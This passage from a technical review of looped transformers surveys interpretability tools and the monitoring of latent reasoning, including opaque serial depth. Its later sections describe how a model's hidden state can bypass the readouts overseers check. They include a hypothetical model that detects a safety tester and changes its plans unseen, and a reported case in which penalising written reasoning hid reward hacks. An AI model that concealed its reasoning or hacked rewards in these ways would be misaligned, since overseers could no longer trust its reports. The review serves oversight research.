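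In a looped model with a maximum depth, an input that never exits early needs no more computation than a full-depth run plus the small amount used to check for exits. Early stopping therefore reduces the average computation but not the worst case. A company that buys hardware for an average of 2.25 steps out of four could need up to 1.78 times as much hardware if every token ran to the end. If the server waits for the slowest token in a batch, one such input also delays all the others.

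## What do intermediate states show when they are decoded?

Early exit requires only that the model's current state decode to a good answer. To follow the model's reasoning, readers also need to know whether the state holds a partial result, whether later steps use that result, and whether the decoding tool has added information that the state does not contain.

### Four decoding tools

Most decoding tools for language models end with the model's own projection onto the vocabulary, a matrix W that gives every token a score. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this projection directly to an intermediate state h:

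logit lens: softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the state, as the model does before its final prediction, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens relies on the intermediate state having the same form as a final one. If a middle layer stores "Paris" in a direction that doesn't affect the scores W produces, the lens won't show it.

The tuned lens adds a correction, a matrix A and a vector b that researchers train separately for each layer:

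tuned lens: softmax(W · (A h + b))

The tuned lens is trained to minimise the divergence between its prediction and the model's final one. This corrects for differences in form between intermediate and final states, but it also rewards the lens for predicting the final answer as early as possible. If states that contain "Italy" often lead to the answer "lira", the lens can learn to output "lira" before the model has computed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the tuned lens skips intermediate results more often than the logit lens does.

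The coda lens first runs the state through Huginn's own output layers, C:

coda lens: softmax(W · norm(C(norm(h))))

These output layers were trained on the states that leave the core, so they suit those states better than W alone does. However, C consists of two full transformer layers, which can compute something new and draw on earlier tokens. The coda lens may therefore show a result that the state itself did not contain.

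A linear probe doesn't use the model's vocabulary. Researchers choose a property, label a set of examples, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the state:

probe: softmax(V h + c)

A probe's parameters V and c are learned, so it can detect information that no single token expresses, such as whether a Sudoku cell breaks a rule. It can also compute something the network did not. If a state stores two numbers a and b separately, a linear probe that predicts a number can learn to output a + b, even though the network never added them.

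Researchers usually guard against this by training a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's. The difference, called selectivity, is low if the first probe succeeds only by memorising examples. This check wouldn't catch the probe that adds a and b, because shuffled labels have no such pattern to learn. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that a property is absent, since the network may store it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

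### Why the lenses disagree about Huginn

Lu and colleagues looked for a hidden chain of reasoning in Huginn, using 2,000 arithmetic questions, each with three one-digit numbers. They told the model to give only the final answer and ran it for 16 steps. It got 19% right.

For 100 of the questions, they tracked how highly each lens ranked the model's final answer after every layer. In many ordinary language models, the logit lens produces a rough early guess that improves smoothly. In Huginn, the answer's rank rose and fell with every pass through the four core layers. The logit lens ranked the answer well after the first three layers and badly after the fourth, while the coda lens did the opposite.

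Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results, using only the layer that suited each lens. In 2 * 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the final one is 7. If the model worked in sequence, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7. They tested this on 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. On average, both results rose quickly in the first few steps, and the final result ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped places at around step 6. This might mean that the model revised its answer using the intermediate result, but they did not test this.

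They conclude that there is little evidence of a readable chain, though they don't rule one out. They decoded only the last token position, which is one reason for caution. A transformer that reads 2 * 3 + 1 from left to right could compute the 6 while reading the 3 and store it at that position, where this test would not find it. Some small looped models do spread their intermediate results over several positions.

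A different tool gives a clearer picture of what Huginn represents. The Jacobian lens multiplies the state by a matrix J before decoding it:

J = average of ∂h(target) / ∂h

The Jacobian lens uses matrices of derivatives, averaged over many prompts, that measure how a small change in the current state would change the state at a chosen later point. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted these matrices for Huginn with targets at the end of every step. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first in the decoded output by step 2 or 3 of 16.

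Each lens worked only on the one or two steps before its own target. The lens that targets the end of the run ranked "Tokyo" first only at steps 14 and 15, so a researcher who used that lens alone would conclude that the answer appeared more than ten steps later than it did.

Wang and Reid also tested whether Huginn builds on its earlier states. The core rereads the encoded prompt at each step, so partway through the run they replaced it with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they made the switch after step 12 of 16, which left only four steps. The old answer faded from the state within about two steps. On these short prompts, Huginn therefore kept recomputing the answer from the prompt rather than building it up over all 16 steps.

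### Do Ouro's changing answers make it faithful?

Language models that write out their reasoning sometimes settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Ouro's developers argue that their model avoids this problem, and they describe its sequence of hidden states as a causally faithful reasoning trace. They call a reasoning process faithful if it follows a correct procedure and changing it would change the answer accordingly.

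They tested this on 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora. The model has to decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing, which is often debatable. For comparison, they trained a probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning. The probe predicted that model's eventual answer almost perfectly, which they take to mean that the written reasoning hardly affected the answer. But in the smaller Ouro model, probes on the state at the end of one step could not reliably predict the answer after the next step. The answers at steps 2 and 3 agreed on 551 pairs, and those at steps 2 and 4 on only 361. After step 4, the answers hardly changed.

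The test shows that Ouro's answer was not fixed at step 2. But agreement on 361 pairs is strangely low for a question with two possible answers, since tossing a coin at each step would give about 500. A general shift away from answering "same" could explain this. If the answer was "same" for 75% of pairs at step 2 and 22% at step 4, and the two sets of answers were independent, they would agree on 0.75 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 0.78, or 36%. The answers would then have changed without any further reasoning about individual pairs.

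The developers also didn't test the second half of their definition of faithfulness. They write that they could not manipulate the hidden reasoning, so they only observed whether answers changed. An ordinary network would also pass this test, because its predictions change between the middle layers and the final one, as Kaya and colleagues found with image classifiers. The evidence supports saying that Ouro revises its answers between steps, but it doesn't justify the word "faithful".

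Ouro's intermediate answers are nevertheless unusually easy to read. The logit lens works well at the end of each step, where the model was trained to make a prediction. In Wang and Reid's tests of the larger model on Wikipedia text, the top token after step 3 matched the final one 92% of the time. This suggests that late revisions are much rarer on ordinary text than on the Quora pairs. The lens is less reliable even a short distance from these points. One layer before the end of the last step, its top token matched the final one 71% of the time.

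The Jacobian lens also revealed partial results in Ouro. On a prompt asking for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the decoded words in the first step were about footwear. From the second step on, the lens gave "Italy", which is not in the prompt but is needed for the answer. When the model added 47 and 38, "eighty" was readable at the end of the second step, but the complete answer did not settle until the fourth. These are single examples, but they are much closer to readable reasoning than a series of next-token guesses.

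### What early predictions can add to late ones

If early and late predictions differ in a systematic way, a model can use the difference to improve its output. Two groups developed this idea independently in the autumn of 2026 and both called it LoopCD, for "contrastive decoding". Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, score each candidate token v by

s(v) = log p(late)(v) − λ × log p(early)(v)

so that a token loses points if an early step already favoured it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, instead continue the change from early to late:

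z' = z(late) + ω × (z(late) − z(early))

where z stands for the logits. Dividing the second formula by 1 + ω shows that both rank the tokens in the same order when λ = ω / (1 + ω). A λ of 0.3, for instance, corresponds to an ω of about 0.43. Yu and colleagues also exclude tokens that the final prediction considers implausible.

Suppose the final logits are 2.0 for "12" and 1.9 for "15", and the early logits were 1.5 and 0.5. The extra steps raised "12" by 0.5 and "15" by 1.4. With ω at 0.3, adding ω times each increase to the final logits gives 2.15 and 2.32, so the model writes "15" instead of "12".

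Neither method needs training. The table shows some of the results. HumanEval tests programming, and AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high school students.

| Model | Test | Normal decoding | LoopCD | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | GSM8K | 33.2% | 36.6% | Yu and colleagues |
| Huginn | HumanEval | 24.4% | 30.5% | Yu and colleagues |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | GSM8K | 78.7% | 81.1% | Yu and colleagues |
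| Ouro Thinking, 1.4 billion | AIME 2025 | 39.0% | 47.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| Ouro Thinking, 2.6 billion | AIME 2024 | 61.9% | 73.3% | Liu and colleagues |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even with 16 attempts at each, the gain of 11 points could come from just a few problems. But the improvement recurs across four families of looped models. On multiple-choice tests, Liu and colleagues also found that LoopCD could match or exceed the normal full-depth score with half the steps, cutting computation by 22.5 to 48.2%.

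Most of the benefit comes from decisions the model is unsure about. Liu and colleagues sorted science questions by the model's confidence. In four models, accuracy rose by 6 to 13 points on the fifth of questions where the model was least confident, and by at most 0.4 points on the fifth where it was most confident. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern within written solutions. They called a token "hard" if the model became confident in it early and then lost confidence. Hard tokens made up about a tenth of Huginn's GSM8K text and were often numbers, operators or words such as "So". Applying LoopCD only to hard tokens gave 2.5 points of the total 3.2-point gain.

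These results suggest that early predictions contain information that the final prediction doesn't fully use. A control experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this. When they contrasted the final prediction with one from a noisy copy of the final state, Huginn's GSM8K score barely changed, so using an arbitrary worse prediction for the contrast is not enough to improve the score.

The early state isn't necessarily a step in a line of reasoning. LoopCD uses the early prediction as an example of what to avoid. Earlier forms of contrastive decoding do the same with a separate, smaller model, whose prediction plays no part in the larger model's reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, Huginn gained most when Liu and colleagues used its first step as the reference, although that step's predictions are nearly worthless by themselves. Accuracy on one science test rose by 3.1 points with step 1,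 but only 0.2 points with step 16, which had nearly converged on the final prediction.

LoopCD is also added to the model from outside, so it shows that a researcher can use the early prediction, but not whether the model's own later steps use it.

### From decoding to intervention

A network can retain a value that it no longer uses, and researchers will still be able to decode that value with a lens or probe. To establish that the network uses the value, they have to change the state and see how this affects the answer.

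One method is to erase the value. If a probe has found it along a direction w, the following formula removes everything the state holds in that direction:

h' = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If erasing a direction makes the answer worse, the network probably depended on something in that direction. If erasing it has no effect, the network may not use the value, or it may store a second copy elsewhere. Rodrigues and Kang's erasures in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model left this question open. Wang and Reid describe one ablation in which removing a single direction seemed to have no effect, but removing ten did have one.

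Activation patching tests a more specific prediction. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of the state from one run into the other, and let the network finish. Suppose one run has reached 6 and will add 1 next, while another has reached 4. If copying the state from the second run into the first changes the first run's answer from 7 to 5, the copied state carried the 4 and the network used it in the next step. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly 5.

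The effect of changing a concept depends on when and where researchers make the change. When Wang and Reid changed a concept in Ouro, they had to repeat the change in every remaining step, because each new step tended to restore the original. A researcher who made the change only once could wrongly conclude that the concept didn't matter.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) combined probing and patching on a task where every intermediate result is known. The input lists the links of a closed chain of 16 nodes in random order, and the model has to name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. Since every input has a new chain, a linear probe can hardly compute the intermediate nodes by itself.

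The looped model has a block of four layers that runs eight times. On four-hop questions, probes could decode the nodes one after another, a few layers apart, and the final node was readable halfway through the run. Patching in states from a run with the same chain but a different starting node confirmed that the model uses these intermediate nodes for its answer. An ordinary 32-layer model could also learn the task at a lower learning rate, but probes found none of the four nodes after the start in its first 25 layers, and all four became readable between layers 26 and 30. Models that solve the same task can therefore differ in whether their intermediate steps can be decoded one at a time.

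### Looped models on longer chains than in training

The most detailed causal tests so far are in *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026). Each input contains a starting value and a list of operations, which the model has to apply in order. In one version of the task, the values are people or things and the operations are relations, as in "the employer of the mother of Anna". The other two versions use modular arithmetic and tables of arbitrary functions. The model was trained on chains of up to 11 operations, with only the final answer scored.

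Liang and colleagues compared two existing designs of small looped transformer. One receives the input again at every step and runs for as many steps as the input has tokens. The other reads the input once and was trained with a random number of steps. Because the designs differ in several ways, the results don't isolate the effect of any one feature.

The design that rereads its input keeps the current value at a fixed position at the end of the input and applies one relation per step. The logit lens recovered the correct intermediate value at that position every time, even on chains somewhat longer than those in training. Liang and colleagues then replaced the state there with one from another example. The model applied the original example's next relation to the other example's value, as expected if it calculates with the stored value.

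The model also has to keep track of which relations it has already applied. Liang and colleagues compared a relation's state just before the model used it with its state two steps later, and took the average difference as a direction. On inputs longer than those in training, they gave the fourteenth relation the later, "consumed" state, and the model skipped it. Accuracy at that point fell to 9.4%. Adding the direction back restored accuracy to its normal level of 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect. The relation in the input stayed the same throughout.

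In the design that reads its input once, each intermediate value appears at the position of the relation that produces it. In 64 chains of 14 operations, Liang and colleagues replaced the state at the fifth position with one from a run that had a different starting value. The next value changed as predicted in 91% of cases, and the final answer did so in 73%. When they replaced the state at the twelfth position, which is beyond the training range, the next value changed as predicted in 56% of cases.

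These experiments also produced the clearest case of a readable value that a network can't use. Shortly after the model computed its second value, the state worked well as a starting point for the next operation, with a score of 0.650. After some more steps, the logit lens still identified the value correctly 96.9% of the time, but the score had dropped to 0.038. Adding another learned direction, which separates "fresh" states from "aged" ones, restored the score to 0.698. Subtracting that direction from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031. Decoding alone would show the right value in both cases and wouldn't explain the failure.

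This deterioration helps explain why the models break down on very long chains. In the design that rereads its input, accuracy between the twelfth and nineteenth operations was 5.5% when the whole input had 30 tokens. It rose to 83.6% when Liang and colleagues inserted the stored state from a run on just the first 20 tokens. The relations were the same in both runs, so the problem was mainly in the stored state. The models also rarely recovered from a mistake. If each operation has a 2% chance of going wrong and no error is corrected, a chain of 30 operations is correct only 55% of the time.

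### Right answers without the expected steps

A model can reach the right answer without computing all the intermediate values that a person would write down. In the arithmetic version of the task, each operation multiplies the current value s by a number x, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

s ← (s × x + 1) mod 50

If x is 10, then s = 3 and s = 8 both give 31. Only the remainder of s after division by 5 matters, so a model can compute the result from x = 10 without the exact value of s. Many of the numbers below 50 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them loses some information about the earlier value. If a prime number such as 11 or 41 replaces 50, no multiplication merges two values in this way, and the model has to use the full value each time.

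The models seem to take advantage of this. Both designs handled longer chains much more often with composite numbers than with primes. With 50, the design that rereads its input answered correctly on longer chains, although its intermediate values were hardly readable until near the end. With 11, the only prime this design mastered, much more of the sequence was readable. Liang and colleagues suggest that models skip distinctions that no longer affect the answer. They didn't show which reduced values the models store instead, but probes could test for candidates such as the remainder after division by 5.

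An explanation that lists every textbook step would therefore be wrong for some of these models, even when their answers are right. Failing to find an expected value is also weak evidence that a model isn't reasoning, since it may be using a simpler quantity.

### Models that reason in continuous vectors

A related kind of model generates a few vectors before its answer, instead of reasoning in words, and feeds each one back in as if it were a token. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied one such model, CODI, which learns to compress written reasoning into vectors. Their version has three layers, generates six vectors and solves the same type of arithmetic problem.

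In the shortest problems, the model receives three numbers and has to compute one intermediate value. For 4, 6 and 3, this value is 4 × 6 + 1 = 25, and the answer is 25 × 3 + 1 = 76, which is 26 modulo 50. Decoding with the logit lens recovered the intermediate value from all six vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71.

Liang and Pan then changed the second input number, which spoils the intermediate value, and restored one vector at a time to its original state. Restoring the first vector recovered the right answer in about 80% of cases, and restoring the second did so in about 70%. Restoring any later vector never helped, although the value could be decoded just as well from those vectors.

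In a second test, Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from reading the vectors and the markers around them, then reopened one source at a time. Any one of the first four vectors was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth vectors therefore hold usable information that patching did not reveal, perhaps because the answer position could still read the original value from the first two. The fifth and sixth failed both tests, so they are the best candidates for values that are readable but unused.

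With four or more operations, only the last one or two intermediate values were still readable, rather than the full sequence. This was true even in problems with 31 operations, and changing the number of vectors between 1 and 20 had no effect on it. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped sharply and even the late values could no longer be read. CODI learned from written solutions that spell out every step, so training on explicit reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will repeat that reasoning internally.

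### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

All the patching results above come from small models on artificial tasks, where researchers know the correct intermediate values in advance. For most questions people ask a language model, nobody knows these values, and it is hard to predict what a patched state should produce.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it allows |
|---|---|
| A logit or coda lens gives a certain token | Read in this way, the state favours that token. |
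| A tuned lens gives the final answer early | A trained linear correction can predict the final answer from this state. |
| A linear probe succeeds and a probe on shuffled labels fails | The state contains enough information for a linear classifier to recover the property. |
| Intermediate answers change from step to step | The earlier answer did not yet determine the final one. |
| Contrasting early and late predictions improves accuracy | The early prediction differs from the late one in a way that helps to correct it. |
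| Erasing a direction changes the answer | On the tested inputs, the network depends on something stored in that direction. |
| A patched state leads to the specific answer that researchers predicted | On the tested inputs, the state carries the value and later steps calculate with it. |
| Patches at every stage of a known procedure have the predicted effects | On the tested inputs, the network carries out that procedure or one very close to it. |

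## Would exposing intermediate answers make oversight easier?

If a company saved a looped model's intermediate answer after every step, an overseer (a person or a second AI model) could log how each answer changed and flag those that reversed late or took an unusual number of steps. The overseer could also check an early draft before the user sees the final text. Reading out these answers adds little computation in a model like Ouro, because each readout is a single projection, while each step runs 24 or 48 layers. Researchers have measured the signals that the logs and flags would rely on but haven't tested them as alarms. Ouro's developers proposed the draft check but reported no test of it.

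### What a log of eight models contains

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) recorded every step of eight looped models, including Huginn and four versions of Ouro. The prompts included mathematics problems and both harmful and harmless requests. For each token of the answer, they looked for the step after which the model's top prediction never changed.

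In six of the eight models, 76 to 89% of answer tokens had settled by the end of step 1, and 90% had settled by step 2 or 3 for most kinds of prompt. In Huginn, only 33% had settled after one step, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 steps. Its top prediction changed about one and a half times per token.

Late reversals are rare in most models but routine in Huginn, so an overseer would need a different alarm threshold for each model. Reversals that are rare for a single token can still be common in a whole answer. If a model settles on 90% of its tokens by step 3, a 300-token answer contains about 30 that change later. An alarm for any late change would go off on almost every answer. A useful alarm would have to pick out the changes that matter, such as a "no" that becomes a "yes".

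An unusually long run looks like a weaker signal, because it is poor evidence that a request was hard or strange. In six-step runs, Ouro's gate signalled a stop three to four steps after the top prediction had stopped changing. In every model, the number of prediction changes per token varied by less than 0.08 from the easiest to the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.

Early predictions may help overseers judge a model's confidence. When the reasoning versions of Ouro predicted the next token of a prompt, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 13–14 percentage points at the first step and by 18–21 at the last. An overseer who used only the final probabilities would trust these models too much.

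Olszowiec and colleagues did not test whether reversals or late exits predict harmful or wrong answers. They cite a related finding that in ordinary reasoning models, changes in a probe's predictions during the written reasoning help predict the model's later behavior. A similar test on looped models would have to compare the logs of answers already known to be harmful with those of answers already known to be harmless.

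### Checking a draft before release

Zhu and colleagues propose building the draft check into speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a predictor that uses less compute propose several tokens for the full model to accept or reject. In Ouro, an early step would write the draft and the last step would verify it. A safety filter would examine the draft before the user saw any of it, and the server would stop or redirect the response if the filter found a violation.

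They argue that early and final predictions are close enough for a filter to check the draft instead of the final text. The evidence for this is mixed. After step 3, the top token usually matches the final one on ordinary text, but Ouro's answers at steps 2 and 4 agreed on only 36% of the Quora question pairs. When the draft and final text differ, the filter has checked text that the user never receives. A server can avoid this by holding back the final text until the filter has checked it. Checking the draft could still give an earlier warning or catch a harmful continuation that later steps remove.

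Drafts from early steps may also be more harmful than the final answer. Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4o grade the responses. The responses became less harmful as the number of steps rose from one to eight, although the models were trained with only four. The smaller model's MMLU score fell from 67.5% at four steps to 64.5% at eight, so better general performance does not explain the gain in safety. A filter on drafts could therefore block responses that later steps would have made safe. A company that uses early exit to save computation may also get more harmful answers.

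### The hidden state goes around the readout

The main objection to all these uses follows from the equation that gives each new hidden state:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x)

The network does not use the intermediate answer y(t) to compute the next step, so deleting every intermediate answer would not change the final one. Everything the readout leaves out still passes to the next step in the hidden state. Ouro passes on 2,048 numbers for each token, while the top prediction is a single choice from the vocabulary. Suppose a model infers at step 2 that its user is probably a safety tester, and changes its plans. The top prediction for the next token may still be "Sure" at every step, in which case the log would not show the change.

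A bottleneck would require a different equation:

h(t+1) = f(embed(y(t)), x)

Here embed turns the chosen token back into a vector, which is all the next step receives from the step before. Written reasoning in an ordinary transformer works roughly like this. Inside the network, information can move up to a later layer or across to a later token, but it can get from the last layer back to the first only as a written token that the model reads as new input. A calculation with more dependent stages than the network has layers therefore has to pass through text.

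Exposing intermediate answers gives people more to read, but the model can still pass information between steps through its hidden state. Like a probe, a side readout can catch some problems, but it provides no assurance that the reasoning behind an answer will appear in it. Forcing Ouro's state through one token per step would provide that assurance. It would also discard nearly everything the previous step had computed.

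### Measuring the opaque part

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this objection in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations that does not pass through a form people can read. It is found by breaking the network into operations on at most two numbers each, marking the readable points, and counting the operations on the longest path between them. Doing more operations in parallel does not increase the depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two, then one.

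Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length. They range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, since there may be a shallower way to compute the same function. Their automatic tool gives bounds about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts.

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point alone. The other is whether training pushed that information to resemble human text, without strong pressure in another direction. Ouro's intermediate answers arguably pass the second test, since training scored each of them against real text. But counting them as readable would not reduce the depth, because the longest path runs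 through the hidden state and bypasses them.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replaced much of this judgement with rules. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their version, a point counts as a bottleneck only if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output there, such as text, code or images.
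- Developers have not added new symbols or continuous vectors to that output.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the output as a code for another kind of data.

A company can apply these rules before it trains a model. But under these rules, ordinary reinforcement learning never disqualifies a bottleneck, even if the training turns the written reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can identify properties of a model's behaviour from what the overseer can observe. They also state that producing text alongside a hidden state does not reduce the depth.

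### Sixty layers, one to four times

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the hidden state, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer. Four of these sums run over the width or a multiple of it, and one runs over all the tokens that attention can read. The constant 17 combines 7 for comparing queries with keys (128 numbers each), 2 for a part of the layer that is four times as wide as the hidden state, and 8 for smaller operations.

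For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17. Each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so one pass has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160.

| Design | Layers run | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, one pass | 60 | 5,160 |
| 60 layers, two passes | 120 | 10,320 |
| 120 layers, one pass | 120 | 10,320 |
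| 60 layers, four passes | 240 | 20,640 |

Two passes through 60 layers have the same depth as one pass through 120, so looping is no more opaque than stacking the same number of layers. The concern is that looping makes depth easy to increase, because another pass needs no new weights. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and the example with four passes exceeds that. They estimate that doubling depth through looping equals years of growth in ordinary models. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to the depth of a single pass.

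A token that exits after two of four passes has a depth of 10,320. Early exit can therefore lower the typical depth but not the maximum, which Sheffield and colleagues consider the most important figure to track.

Some ways of saving memory greatly increase the depth. If a server caches only each token's last step, information from the end of one token's run enters the start of the next run without passing through text, so the depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In the four-pass example, each further token could add up to three passes, or 15,480, to the depth, so a thousand tokens could bring it to about 15 million. Ragged KV does not have this effect, because it only replaces missing deep entries with shallower ones.

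Opaque serial depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning a model does. In Olszowiec and colleagues' logs, most of the looped models settled on a prediction for most tokens in one step, and the remaining steps mainly increased confidence in it. The measure can also be misleading. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth to a flaw in their definition, because the depth comes from a long series of operations that involve very little computation.

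### Rewarding a model for stopping early

Early exit could also help oversight by limiting how much a model computes before it has to write something down. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a post from a project with Geodesic Research, proposes rewarding a model for stopping as early as it can. When the next token is easy to predict, an ordinary model can use its remaining layers for hidden work that prepares for later tokens. A model that stops early on easy tokens loses that opportunity, so it would have to write out more of its intermediate results to solve a hard problem.

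The project adds exit points at every fifth layer of an ordinary language model. At each one, the model stops at random with a learned probability, as in PonderNet. Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to reproduce its own full-depth predictions while exiting at layers whose predictions are already close to the final ones. The second uses reinforcement learning with roughly this objective:

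reward = task success − a × (average exit depth) − b × (change from the original model's predictions)

A higher value of *a* puts more pressure on the model to stop early, so a developer could set it high for dangerous applications and low where performance matters most.

The team trained a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on the first stage and tested it on 50 GSM8K problems. GPT-5 graded the answers' coherence out of ten. A setting called the KL factor controls how closely an early prediction must match the final one before the model learns to exit there.

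| KL factor | Tokens that exit early | Layers saved | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 8.1% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |

With a KL factor of 1, nearly half the tokens exit early, but most of those exit between layers 20 and 25. On average, the model skips fewer than two of its 28 layers, which leaves plenty of room for hidden computation. The setting that skips more than six layers makes the text almost incoherent.

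These results show that the model can learn to exit at different layers for different tokens, but not that it writes out more of its reasoning, which is the purpose of the method. That effect would have to come mainly from the second stage, which the team had not finished. The team also warns that the model might learn to write filler that looks like reasoning, and plans to alter the written steps to see whether the answer changes. They have not yet tested larger models or other kinds of task.

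The reward also has a loophole, because it penalises average depth. A model could exit early on 99 easy tokens and use all its layers for hidden planning on the hundredth, leaving the maximum opaque serial depth unchanged. In a looped model, the same kind of reward would penalise the number of steps, much like the ponder cost in Graves's networks. Ouro's very low scores with a single step suggest that a strong penalty would reduce performance there too.

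### DiffusionGemma, where the drafts feed the next step

Visible drafts are part of the computation in DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google DeepMind. It starts with a block of random tokens and rewrites the whole block up to 48 times. It usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, once its predictions are confident and no longer change. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) examines what people can learn from the intermediate steps.

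Each step passes on the current draft and one vector per position:

s(t) = Σ p(t, k) × e(k)

where p(t, k) is the probability of token k and e(k) is the vector that represents it. This blend of all possible tokens can carry more than the one token visible in the draft. If people cannot interpret it, the opaque serial depth at 48 steps is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it was built from. If they can, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times as much.

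To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited what the vectors could carry. One version kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, and another kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Both scored as well as the full model on tests of programming, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a nearby token in the final text, even at the first steps. With the top eight, many tokens had no clear connection to the text. Most of these were probably noise, but Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

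This is stronger evidence than decoding a side branch, because the experiment restricted the channel that the next step depends on. But the restricted vectors still contain exact probabilities, so they can carry more information than a list of words. Sheffield and colleagues would not count even the restricted version as a bottleneck, because they exclude any blend of token vectors. They place DiffusionGemma among the designs with high depth and doubt that interpretability tools can fully replace written reasoning. The disagreement is partly about timing, since Engels and colleagues accept a test on a finished model, while Sheffield and colleagues want a verdict before training starts.

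Engels and colleagues also tested monitorability directly. In one type of test, a monitor reads a model's reasoning and answer and tries to infer whether a change to the prompt influenced them. Monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. Long answers favour DiffusionGemma in this comparison, because it writes them in several blocks and passes only text from one block to the next. The one public test of misbehaviour provided no evidence, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it.

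Some of DiffusionGemma's drafts contained information missing from the final text, which an overseer could see if the drafts were logged. Engels and colleagues asked the model for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" replacing the last digit of any term that ends in 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following terms, and only then replaced it. In another test, the model had to count the square numbers between 400 and 800 and give the answer before the reasoning. Its draft gave the wrong answer, 9, until the model had filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8.

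One could run the same kind of test on Ouro by replacing its hidden state between steps with a blend of a few likely tokens. This replacement would probably do more damage in Ouro than in DiffusionGemma, because DiffusionGemma already builds its vectors out of token vectors and nothing restricts Ouro's state in this way. Engels and colleagues say that their results depend heavily on such design choices and that a lot of reinforcement learning might make later models more opaque.

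### Pressure on what overseers read

Once overseers rely on intermediate answers, developers may be tempted to train a model until those answers look harmless. An accident at Google illustrates the risk for written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for reward hacks, which are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning.

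The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During this small run, which was not part of any production model, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks would have become about four times as common. In a similar run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

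This is only an analogy for looped models, because Google's penalty affected written sentences, not predictions between steps. A model that writes out its reasoning rereads those sentences and may need them to solve the task, so removing them can hurt its performance. A looped model does not read its intermediate answers, so they might be even easier to suppress. Training could change them while the same information continues through parts of the state that the readout ignores. On the other hand, Ouro's training also scores every intermediate answer against real text, which would discourage such changes. A next-token prediction also rarely contains anything as explicit as an admission of cheating, so there may be less to suppress.

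Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same caution seems sensible for intermediate answers, so an overseer who wants them to stay informative should keep them out of the training signal.

### Describing a whole state in words

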